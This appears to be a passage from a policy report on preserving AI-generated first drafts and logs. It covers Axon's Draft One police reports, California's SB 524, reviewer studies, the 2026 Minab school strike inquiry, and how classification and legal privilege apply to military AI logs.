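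The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer can request a draft five minutes later. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. The officer can also type or dictate extra details, which the guide compares to "an informal memo for your eyes only". A language model then turns the transcript and these details into a first-person narrative.

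The model does not use the video. If a suspect silently reached toward his waistband, the draft will include it only if somebody mentioned it aloud or the officer added it. Where the model lacks information, it may leave a bracketed placeholder for the officer to fill in. Background sound can also end up in the report. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes how a Disney film playing during a police call in Heber City, Utah, led to a report in which the officer turned into a frog.

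The officer revises the draft and types their name under a statement that the report is accurate and that they are willing to testify to it. Axon's default settings block drafts about felonies and about incidents that led to an arrest, but an agency can lift both blocks.

### Why Axon did not store the drafts

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One saved neither the original draft nor later versions. The draft disappeared once the officer copied the text into another records system and closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft contained. Some departments could not list their AI-written reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from a four-month period only because each carried a disclosure that staff could search for.

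In a recorded discussion that EFF quotes, an Axon product manager said the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon official argued that nobody would require an officer using a word processor to save every draft. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of Axon's software and the officer. Axon's comparison is less convincing because the software writes the first version.

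The product manager's reason was at least realistic. Storing the drafts would have cost almost nothing, but a defense lawyer could have asked for them.

Axon did keep some information about officers' edits. According to its *FAQ* (2025), the company used a language model to compare drafts with submitted reports for agencies that joined a data program. It removed personal details and could keep summaries of the changes for up to seven years. Axon could therefore study how officers generally edited its drafts, but a defense lawyer could not find out what one officer had changed.

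### What California's law requires

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires a police report written wholly or partly with AI to identify each program used and state prominently that AI helped write it. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. For as long as the agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio used in the report.

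According to EFF, Utah's SB 180 requires a police report written with AI to include a disclaimer and the officer's certification that they checked it for accuracy, while California also requires the first draft to be kept. Wyoming has no disclosure or retention rule, according to SmarterArticles, though several departments there are testing such tools.

California law does not require the audit trail to include the prompt, the model identifier or the edits. The statute doesn't mention changes, although the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes the trail as one of "subsequent changes". Comparing the first draft with the signed report shows a reviewer the total difference, but not who made each change or in what order.

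An earlier version of the bill, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required agencies to keep every draft. KVPR reported in *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) that the Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police union group, objected that this would burden short-staffed forces and create broad liability. Legislators then limited the requirement to the first draft, which the law defines as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence".

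In the invented strike annotation example, the final rule would save the draft that warned about displaced families, but not Major A's request for one sentence or the shortened second draft. An investigator who compared the two surviving texts might wrongly conclude that Major A had deleted the warning by hand.

The law applies to systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it probably doesn't cover an officer who types a few facts into a general chatbot and pastes the answer into a report. The Federation of American Scientists' memo mentions a federal immigration agent who used ChatGPT to produce reports. A judge remarked that this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". A California statute might not bind a federal agent, but local officers can use the same chatbot.

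Under SB 524, a draft does not count as the officer's statement, so details the model made up do not become the officer's account merely because the agency saved them. This provision would suit military records well, since a military lawyer would have the same reason to want that protection.

### Axon's retention setting

EFF warned in July 2025 that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply with the bill. Axon's guide describes a new retention feature scheduled for December 2025, just before the law took effect. It saves the model's text from before the officer inserted it into the report and began editing, but not the edited versions. The setting is off by default, so an agency has to turn it on. Axon says this avoids storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies.

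The details an officer types or dictates are part of the prompt, but they are still lost. The log shows only that the officer supplied some. Suppose the saved draft states that a suspect reached into his waistband, and nothing in the recording supports this. The saved draft would look the same whether this was the officer's eyewitness account, dictated from memory, or a detail the model invented in error.

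Draft One also has buttons that shorten or lengthen a draft before the officer inserts it. The guide doesn't make clear whether the saved "original" is the text from before or after the officer uses them. If it is the later text, any caveat the model dropped while shortening would be missing from the saved draft too, and the agency would lose the kind of evidence that matters in Major A's case.

An optional setting deletes each draft when the agency deletes the footage it was based on. An agency that keeps reports longer than footage would break California's rule by using this setting, and the guide advises such agencies to leave it off.

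### Costs, compliance and court use in 2026

Before the law took effect, a spokesperson for the Fresno police told KVPR that complying would not be especially burdensome. Draft One already produced a disclosure and the required audit trail, so the department mainly had to arrange storage for first drafts and put the disclosure on every printed page. No agency appears to have published its actual costs since then. Under the law, the state reimburses local agencies if a state commission finds that the law imposed costs on them, so any claims may eventually include cost figures.

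The duty has not stopped other California departments from considering the technology. San Diego's police had banned AI-written reports earlier in 2026, but on 31 July they asked companies for information about drafting tools, according to McWhinney (2026) in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*. They estimated that a contract would be worth between $500,000 and $3 million. The police union wanted the city to fund staffing first, according to Aarons (2026) in *San Diego Police Department explores AI for report writing and training*.

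Officers can get around the record by copying and pasting. An article in the Kiowa County Press describes police chiefs who did not know which reports officers had written with Draft One, because officers had pasted its text into reports they presented as their own. Axon's software still lets an officer copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before signing. The log would still show the request for a draft, so a supervisor could find undisclosed uses by comparing the log with the department's reports.

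No court appears to have ruled on a first draft kept under SB 524, which has been in effect for less than a year. Prosecutors have had more influence so far. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses all police narratives written with AI assistance. Its memo, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, describes an "otherwise excellent" report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. It warns that an officer who testifies that such a report is accurate will be proven wrong. A saved draft could show that the model added the absent officer, but it would also show that the officer who signed the report missed the mistake.

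### What edits prove about human review

Comparing the first draft with the signed report shows what people changed. It is harder to establish whether the comparison also shows how carefully they read. No police study appears to have reported how much text officers change in AI drafts. The most relevant research has tested whether people notice faults.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked experienced police officers to correct prewritten reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the faults, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. The Federation of American Scientists memo, written by the project's organizer, does not give the number of officers or the share of faults they missed. It also notes that the officers had no training in editing AI text and may have taken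 less care in a university exercise than they would on duty.

In a larger study, *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (May 2026), the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues had 92 supervisors assess 80 police reports. The supervisors averaged about 22 years' experience of approving reports, and officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the supervisors did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. They still rated these reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

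The accuracy result is fairly weak evidence. Its p-value was 0.038, and accuracy was one of five qualities that the supervisors rated. If AI made no difference to any of five independent ratings, there would still be about a 23% chance of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The supervisors also rated how accurate the reports seemed, rather than checking them against the events. An earlier double-blind study by Axon, with 24 experts, found Draft One's narratives better than officers' own in terminology and coherence and similar in completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but none of those qualities is accuracy. The coin-flip result matters more for record-keeping, because it suggests that supervisors cannot pick out AI-assisted reports for extra checking by reading the finished text.

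Few edits can mean that the draft was good or that the reader was careless, and as drafts improve it becomes harder to tell which. Suppose careful readers receive 500 drafts and careless readers receive another 500, with no more than one error in each draft. Careful readers correct 90% of the errors, careless readers correct 10%, and nobody makes any other changes.

| Situation | Missed or unchanged: careful readers | Missed or unchanged: careless readers | Careless readers' share |
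|---|---|---|---|
| One draft in five has an error; count unchanged drafts | 410 | 490 | 54% |
| Three drafts in five have an error; count unchanged drafts | 230 | 470 | 67% |
| Every draft has a planted error; count missed plants | 50 | 450 | 90% |

If one draft in five has an error and careless readers handle half of the drafts, an unchanged draft is very weak evidence that its reader was careless. Missing a planted error is much stronger evidence, provided that the error is about as hard to notice as a real one.

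Axon offers planted errors, but they are deliberately absurd. One of the guide's examples is that an "international spy network was revealed to be a group of highly trained squirrels." The software blocks the report until the officer removes every such sentence. All submitted reports therefore pass, and an officer can pass by skimming for absurd sentences without checking the facts. A more informative test would plant a plausible error, such as a wrong time, record whether the officer caught it, and then correct it automatically.

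Agencies can also require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words. This makes the edit history less useful as evidence of careful review. With a 400-word draft and a 20% threshold, an officer has to change 80 words even if the draft is perfect. Moving or deleting words counts as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement by cutting a paragraph that ought to stay. Edit counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to care. For example, Axon is developing a feature that learns each agency's style so that officers have less to change.

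The time an officer spends reading a draft is useful to know mainly when it is too short for a real review. Draft One's logs record when the software generated a draft and when the officer signed, and the officer can't have spent longer than that interval reading it.

A record that the officer replayed the recording would be better evidence that they checked the draft, though an officer with a clear memory might not need to replay it. Axon's logs record when a user opens a piece of evidence. However, when an agency creates a new type of user account, that account cannot play recordings by default. Unless an administrator changes this setting, an officer with such an account can generate a draft from the transcript but cannot check it against the recording.

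### What applies to strike records

California's experience suggests that saving a first draft is technically easy. Axon planned to add the feature within about five months of EFF's report, and the law applies to police departments of all sizes. A combatant command has far greater technical resources than a police department. It could also copy California's retention period by keeping the first draft for as long as it keeps the target folder. It would need to go further than California by saving the prompts too, because the notes that disappear in Draft One and Major A's request for one sentence both show how much the first draft alone can leave unexplained.

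Planted errors are harder to use in military records, because a false sentence in a live strike annotation could reach the commander if the software failed to correct it. Commands could avoid this by testing staff on copies of old annotations, though officers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

Police reports also have an independent check that strike annotations often lack. The body camera recorded the incident, so a lawyer can compare the draft with the audio it was generated from and with video that the model never used. A strike annotation rests on intelligence reports that may be wrong, so a reviewer can confirm that the model summarized Report 118 perfectly and still not know who was in the annex.

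The greatest difference between police reports and military records is who asks for the first draft. California's public defenders, whose clients may go to prison because of a police report, sponsored SB 524. King County's prosecutors could reject AI-written narratives because police need prosecutors to bring charges. A commander could refuse to approve an annotation without its first draft, but few people outside the command can do the same. Strike files are usually classified and seldom reach a court. The people with the strongest reason to ask for the first draft, such as the families of those killed, will often not know that the annotation exists.

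## The Minab school strike and the questions a log could answer

After a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, many people outside the command asked for the records. Within two weeks, more than 160 members of Congress had written to the Secretary of Defense about the strike, and most of them wanted to know what part AI had played. By late November, the military had not published its findings.

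### The strike and the death toll

The provincial governor said the strike hit at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school was on the same block as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed that the nearby watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls painted blue and pink. Air Force Times noted that the school had its own website.

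Reported death tolls range from 150 to 182, and most come from Iranian officials. The lowest, which counts only students, came from Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, according to The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites Iranian state media for the highest, 168 children and 14 adults. The National reported at least 168 deaths, citing unverified reports from Iranian authorities, and The New York Times reported at least 175, citing Iranian officials.

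The Minab prosecutor's count of the dead is the most detailed and one of the lowest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child, for a total of 156. Crust News is a small partisan outlet, but O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives the same total and the same number of children. The prosecutor's figure is probably the best available. The pupils were 73 boys and 47 girls, although most reports describe a girls' school and 46 senators wrote in March that most of the dead were girls.

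### Reported findings and claims about AI

In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary investigation told The New York Times that officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated data. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency and still labeled the school building as a military target. Investigators did not yet know whether the agency had newer information, or why nobody had checked.

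Later reports partly answered both questions. An intelligence analyst had noted in 2019 that the site had changed from a naval facility to a school, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Long-Awaited Report* (2026). But the analyst had recorded this in a system not connected to the authoritative targeting database, and the planners used imagery that was several years old and showed no school. Cohen's sources added that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date.

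The evidence about AI is much weaker. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March said that investigators had looked into AI models and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In October, however, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the unreleased final report blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI. Both accounts could be true. If Maven, the military's targeting software, correctly displayed an old entry and officers trusted it because it was on the screen, then the software worked as designed but officers relied on it too much. "Overreliance" could also mean something different, and the public cannot check the report's wording.

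Some published accounts go further than this evidence. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had ended up on "an AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. The New York Times' much fuller account of the preliminary findings mentions no such list. Journalists also disagree about what the language model Claude does inside Maven. According to The New York Times, it helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets, whereas The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) lists generating targets among its tasks. Even a few pages of the log would probably resolve that disagreement.

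### The questions from Congress

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats sent the Secretary of Defense a letter that asked, among other things:

1. Did the military use AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target?
2. If so, did a human verify that the target was accurate?
3. What role did AI have in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations during the campaign?

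A log of prompts, retrieved sources, model identifiers and edits would help with all three, but it would not completely answer any of them.

### Whether AI selected the school

"Identify" could mean that software proposed the building as a new target, or that it found an existing database entry and moved it up a list. The first seems unlikely, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had already coded the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command. The entry's history could settle this. If the entry dates from before late 2024, when Claude became part of Maven, Claude cannot have proposed the target.

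The log would be the best evidence of what happened to the entry afterwards. It would show whether a model had ranked the site, which version did so, how high it placed the site and what the officers had asked for. A log with no record of the site would be harder to interpret, because the planners might not have used a language model for this target, or the software might not have logged that part of their work. Maven began as a project to analyze drone footage with computer vision, which involves no prompts, so even a complete log of prompts could omit an AI system that had examined the building.

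No record could show whether the school would still have been hit if the planners had worked without AI. A slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph, or it might have led to the same strike a week later. Reviewers could rerun the logged request many times to see whether the model consistently ranked the site highly, but they could not rerun the decisions of the officers who read the list.

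Anthropic, which makes Claude, cannot answer the question either. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", because the company does not have access. Amodei still thought the military had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objects, rightly it seems, that nobody can know this without knowing how the military used the model. Amodei may have been relying on assurances from officials or on the way Maven is meant to work, but neither is evidence about a particular strike.

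With an ordinary commercial system, investigators could check whether the customer's log is complete by comparing it with the vendor's records. They cannot check the military's log this way if Anthropic has no record of the requests made through Maven.

### Whether a person checked the target

A good log would show which account opened the target's entry, whether the user looked at the imagery, and when someone approved the target. Suppose, hypothetically, that an officer opened the entry at 02:10:05 and approved the target at 02:10:17 without opening any imagery. No one can properly check a building in 12 seconds, so the log would show that the officer had not properly checked the target at that stage.

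A log would not rule out an earlier check elsewhere. According to The New York Times, officers at Central Command are responsible for checking the data they receive. When the data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Much of this work could have happened months before the war, outside any AI tool. An investigator would need the target folder, which records which agencies had confirmed the target's description, along with the agencies' requests for imagery and testimony from the people involved.

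The log could show whether commanders bypassed warnings, as reported, if it recorded which warnings appeared on whose screen and what the person did next. It would show that they did so out of "expediency" only if someone had typed in that motive. An officer might have dismissed a warning because of pressure to produce targets, or because the same warning appeared on almost every entry and had become meaningless. Each cause would need a different remedy, and interviews would probably be the only way to determine which applied.

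### Whether AI informed the legal judgment

The third question is the closest to the invented strike annotation. Air Force Times reported that Maven uses Claude to draft automated legal justifications for each strike. It did not name a source, and no example appears to be public. If the report is right, a log could show whether a model drafted the justification for the Minab strike, what the draft said about civilians and whether a lawyer changed it.

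Even so, the drafting might be faultless. A model given an entry describing a naval building would justify striking a naval building, and a lawyer who compared the two would find that they agreed. The log would then usefully show that neither the model nor the lawyer had distorted the intelligence, but it would not explain why the intelligence was wrong.

Whether the strike was lawful depends partly on what precautions were feasible. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab, Crust News reported. The mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and attributed the outdated database entry to something worse than negligence. The State Department dismissed the report as not credible. Records could settle some of the facts behind this dispute, such as who had seen the warnings. But lawyers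 could accept the same log and still reasonably disagree about how much checking was feasible on the first day of a war.

Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) argues that the military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, whether or not it used AI. That is a good reason not to treat the log as the main evidence. Without a log of prompts, reporters relied on satellite images, video and anonymous officials to establish within two weeks that the United States was probably responsible and that the data was outdated.

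### Why the dates of sources matter more than prompts

If stale data caused the error, the prompt is unlikely to reveal much, because a request such as "Rank the naval sites near Minab by importance" would have been ordinary. The retrieved sources and their dates would be the most useful part of the log, because they would show what information reached the model and where a warning disappeared.

| What the log shows | Where to look for the failure |
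|---|---|
| The tool received only the old database entry | The databases, or the search that drew on them |
| The tool received the entry with a warning about its age, and the output left the warning out | The model or its standing instructions |
| The output contained the warning, and an officer deleted it | The person who edited the text |
| The output contained the warning, and a commander approved the target anyway | The approval |
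| The tool received the 2019 remark about the school, and the output still described a military building | The model |

According to the press accounts, the 2019 remark was in an unconnected system, and commanders went ahead with the strike despite warnings. Both the databases and the approval process may therefore have failed, whether or not a language model was used between them.

The log records what the tool retrieved, so it would not include a remark in a system that the tool could not search. A reviewer would see only an old entry and would have to search the other system to learn that somebody had recognized the school in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* identifies the Defense Intelligence Agency's two databases as MIDB and MARS, and a full inquiry would need the history of the entry in both.

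For targeting, the log needs the date when someone last observed the site as well as the date when someone last edited its database entry. Suppose a clerk corrected the spelling of "Minab" in January 2026 in an entry based on a 2013 photograph. The database might then date the entry January 2026, and a log that copied only that date would make the intelligence look a month old.

If a searchable log recorded the date of each source, a reviewer could list every target in the campaign based on imagery older than the Joint Chiefs' five-year limit for rechecking, including targets where the strike harmed no civilians. The list would show whether Minab was an isolated lapse or one of several hundred. Software could also use the dates before a strike to hold back old entries until someone had checked them.

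The strongest case for keeping such records is probably that investigators could compare them and find the same false assumption in a hundred files, whereas a single inquiry might find it only once. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis thinks AI can speed up such errors, and that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards.

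### What an earlier set of strike records revealed

Azmat Khan made this kind of comparison for the air war against the Islamic State in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, which The New York Times published in December 2021. Khan and the newspaper had obtained 1,311 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. In them, the military judged most of the reports not credible.

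The same mistakes recurred across the assessments. Staff had interpreted ambiguous video as confirming what they already expected to see, and had missed civilians because they watched a site too briefly or from a poor angle. In Ramadi in 2015, they saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position. A review after the strike found that the object was a child. Some of the files included logs of the typed chat between the people conducting a strike, which showed what they believed while they were deciding. These logs are the closest thing in the collection to a record of prompts and answers. Like such a record, they are valuable because nobody wrote them afterwards to justify the strike.

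None of the 1,311 assessments contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action, and few included a serious attempt to identify root causes or lessons. The military had evidence of a pattern for years but apparently made little use of it. A command could neglect even perfect AI logs in the same way.

The files also had gaps that became visible only when reporters visited the sites. Military investigators had visited the scene in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. The assessments listed misidentifying civilians as fighters as a factor in only 4% of cases. At the sites the reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The assessments mentioned dead or injured children in 27% of cases, compared with 62% in the reporting on the ground. These differences are large, but they don't measure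 exactly how much the military missed, because the reporters did not visit a random sample of sites.

One of the worst cases was Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria that US forces bombed in July 2016. The military initially reported killing 85 fighters, and later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have been among the dead. Khan found that the strike had killed more than 120 villagers. People who believe they hit a military target tend to write that belief into the record, however carefully they keep it. The same would be true of an AI log for the school in Minab, where every entry could be complete and authentic but still describe a naval base.

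### Who has been able to read the findings

Khan's analysis was possible only because outsiders obtained the files. The first Freedom of Information Act requests dated from March 2017, and the newspaper had to sue the Defense Department and Central Command. After more than four years, it had fewer than half of the roughly 2,900 assessments the military had made in the period.

The Minab records have so far been even harder to obtain. In March the military opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who fired the missiles (Michigan Public, 2026). A White House spokesperson said on 10 March that the Defense Department would release a full report. A general from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April, but Central Command kept them. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was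 "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June, senators tried to force the release through the annual defense bill.

By July, even people inside the military were complaining about the lack of access. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews so that only a handful of officers could read them, although commanders still ordering strikes could have learned from them. No one had ordered the detailed review of all the relevant intelligence that the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out after a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace this review and that the two could not run at the same time. The official attributed the delay after April to failures that went back years and needed further study.

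President Trump told Fox News in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." He may be right about some matters, such as what the commanders were thinking, but a report could probably be conclusive about where the coordinates came from, since a database normally records who changed an entry and when.

According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the Secretary of Defense's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report had been almost finished for months. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings had still not been released. On 6 December, Press TV's *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026) mentioned a lawsuit filed over the strike.

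If Central Command had kept a complete AI log, it would presumably now be with the interviews. The general's investigators could have used it, which might have made their report more accurate. But Congress, the families and most of the military would know no more about the role of AI than they do now. The senators who wrote in July asked for much less than the raw records. They wanted "an unclassified accounting of what happened", which could answer the House's first two questions with little more than the date of the database entry, whether a model had ranked it, and when a person last checked it.

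## Classified logs, disclosure and legal privilege

An AI log that contains intelligence reports is normally classified at least as highly as those reports, so it would be much harder to publish than an unclassified account of a strike. Executive Order 13526 of December 2009 sets the classification rules and was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives. Information is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether its release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. To read it, a person needs a clearance at that level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know it for their work.

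### How an AI draft gets its markings

Only designated senior officials may classify new information. Everyone else carries existing markings over into new documents, which is called derivative classification. The Department of Defense manual *DoD Information Security Program* (2012, last amended January 2025) applies this to anyone "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating classified information in a new form". A model's summary of a Secret report fits that description. The model can't hold a clearance, so the duty to mark the draft presumably falls on the officer who asked for it, and the official who signs it has the main responsibility for correct markings. According to the manual, paraphrasing can change the classification level. Since a model paraphrases every time it drafts, an officer should check the level of each new version.

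Drafters of such documents must mark each portion of their drafts and "keep records of the sources they use". If they use more than one source, they must include or attach a list. These rules bind the combatant commands, so part of a log is already compulsory for a classified strike annotation, whether or not the National Archives would count the log as a record. However, an officer could comply with a short list of report numbers, which would not show the passages the model received. It may also be impossible to tell which retrieved reports influenced a sentence, so it is safest to attach the tool's own list of everything it retrieved.

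### When harmless prompts become secret together

A log can need a higher classification than any item in it, because the items together can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) calls this classification by compilation.

Suppose that over one week, five staff officers ask an unclassified chatbot about the tides at a foreign port, the moon on 14 March, the weight limit of a bridge near the port, hospitals with burns units, and the local words for "stay indoors". Each answer is available in a library, but the log keeps all five questions on one server, where a reader could infer a night landing, its date and the road inland. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil, on the GenAI.mil portal, is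 for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. If the officers had used that portal, the log might belong on a Secret network even though none of them had broken a rule.

The Department of Defense tells classifiers to avoid classifying a collection merely because it is large, unless they can explain the damage its release would cause. A million requests to tidy up emails should therefore stay unclassified. An official with classification authority has to make any decision to classify a collection and write it into a guide for others to follow. This is difficult for prompts because the revealing pattern appears only after people have typed them. The official could use the guide to address this in advance, for example by classifying one planning staff's prompts about one country as Secret as soon as the system collects them.

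Software may eventually help with the marking. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered a trial of an Air Force system of AI-aided classification tools. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that such tools could reduce overclassification but might also make mistakes faster. He also said that an adversary could piece together a secret from fragments released separately.

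### One annotation with three sources

Suppose Major A writes an annotation for another building, and the tool retrieves three sources. The first is an unclassified street map that shows a clinic 300 meters away. The second is Surveillance Report 131, which is Secret but releasable to Britain. It records that aerial surveillance detected nobody in the building on three nights. The third is Report 7, in which an intelligence agency's informant, a cook, says that four families sleep there. Report 7 is Top Secret and originator controlled, so the agency decides who else may receive it. The military permits only limited use of this marking, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Info Security Program Changes*.

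The model's first draft repeats the cook's account, so it carries the markings of Report 7. Major A removes the account, and the agency approves a vaguer sentence at the Secret level: "Other reporting suggests that civilians may sleep in the building." The final annotation is Secret and releasable to Britain, although it draws on all three sources. The full log is Top Secret and originator controlled, because it contains Report 7 and the first draft.

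The command could instead keep those two texts on a Top Secret network and put only their reference numbers, version dates and hashes in the main log. The table applies only to readers who need the material for their work.

| Reader | Final annotation | Full log | Log with references only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US planner with Secret clearance | Yes | No | Yes |
| British liaison officer | Yes | No | Only if someone clears the prompts and edits for release |
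| Outside investigator with Top Secret clearance | Yes | Only with the agency's permission | Yes |
| Colonel B, with Top Secret clearance and on the agency's distribution list | Yes | Yes | Yes |

From the references, the investigator can see that the tool retrieved a third source and that Major A then changed the draft. The investigator can ask the agency for two documents instead of the whole log, but still has to read them to judge whether "civilians may sleep in the building" was a fair version of "four families sleep there". The separation also has to be thorough, because a prompt from Major A such as "Take out the cook" would reveal what the references were supposed to hide.

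### Spies, insiders and suppliers

A log of prompts would be an attractive target for espionage because an enemy could learn from it what a command doesn't know and is worried about, and not only what it knows, as with a target folder. Large searchable collections have leaked before. In 2010 the Army analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of field reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. Any central log would also need computer support staff, and Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman who posted classified documents in an online chat group, had that kind of job. Misuse could also be pettier, such as a superior searching for a subordinate's naive questions before writing a performance review.

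Separate networks limit the damage from a leak but make the log harder to assemble. An officer might look up background on the unclassified portal, draft on the Secret network and check an informant's report on the Top Secret one, leaving part of the record on each. Moving a file to a more secret network is fairly easy, but moving it down requires a check that nothing more sensitive goes with it. A complete log would therefore tend to end up on the highest network, where the fewest people could read it. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force is giving priority to automated multi-level security. Such a system can hold material at several levels while showing each user only what they are cleared to see.

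The Department of Defense allows classified information into combat areas only as the mission requires, which is a good reason to store the full log at a rear headquarters.

Suppliers' engineers may want to read failed exchanges to fix a model. The military could often give them error codes and version numbers without the text, or let cleared engineers read the text on government premises. It doesn't appear to have published the terms for ChatGPT Mil. If the military shuts suppliers out completely, investigators will have no second set of records to compare with the military's own.

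### Protecting a log without destroying it

Access tiers are probably the most useful protection. Records staff could see only times, document numbers and model versions. Investigators could also see prompts and edits, while source texts would keep the restrictions set by their originators. Exporting more than a few entries could require two people, and a second log could record who opened the first.

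The outside copy of the latest hash could stay on an ordinary unclassified system, because nobody can work backwards from a good hash to a long text. Short texts are easier to recover. If a field contained one of 200 town names, a spy could hash all 200 and see which one matched. Adding a long, secret random number to each field before hashing it prevents this.

Hashes can also help verify the visible text in a redacted copy. If the software hashes each field separately with a random number and computes the entry's hash from those results, a redacted copy can show a hidden field's hash in place of its text. A congressional committee that received the copy and the random numbers for the visible fields could recompute the entry's hash and confirm that nobody had altered the visible text. The committee would still have to trust someone else about the hidden text, such as cleared inspectors who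 could read the full version and report whether the redactions concealed anything important.

### Who could obtain the material

Members of Congress have a stronger claim to these records than the public, since the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives no authority to withhold information from Congress. Committees can issue subpoenas, and Congress makes the final decision under some declassification procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*. But the department can still delay for months, as it has with the Minab investigation.

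The Defense Department's inspector general has a statutory right to the department's records. The secretary of defense can block an inquiry that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must explain the reasons to Congress.

At a court-martial, the defense might want the log more than the prosecution does. An officer charged over a bad strike could use it to show that the model had left a warning out of the draft the officer saw. Under Military Rule of Evidence 505, the government can claim a privilege for classified information. The judge can then read the material privately and approve a redacted version or a summary. If the defendant cannot have a fair trial without the withheld material, the judge can dismiss the charges.

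A civil suit by a victim's family would face the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. The widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash had asked for the Air Force's accident report, and the Court upheld the government's refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, dealt largely with mechanical and maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board. The case is a good reason to have an independent reader check what a secrecy claim covers.

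Anyone else can make a FOIA request, and the Army's memorandum requires system owners to be able to retrieve prompts to answer such requests. Different exemptions would cover different parts of the log.

| Part of the log | Most likely ground for withholding it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence reports and drafts that repeat them | Exemption 1, classified information |
| A lawyer's questions and drafts | Exemption 5, attorney–client privilege |
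| Planners' tentative questions and drafts | Exemption 5, deliberative process |
| Names of junior staff | Exemption 6, personal privacy |
| Model identifier, times and standing instructions | Exemption 1 if classified, otherwise a weak case |

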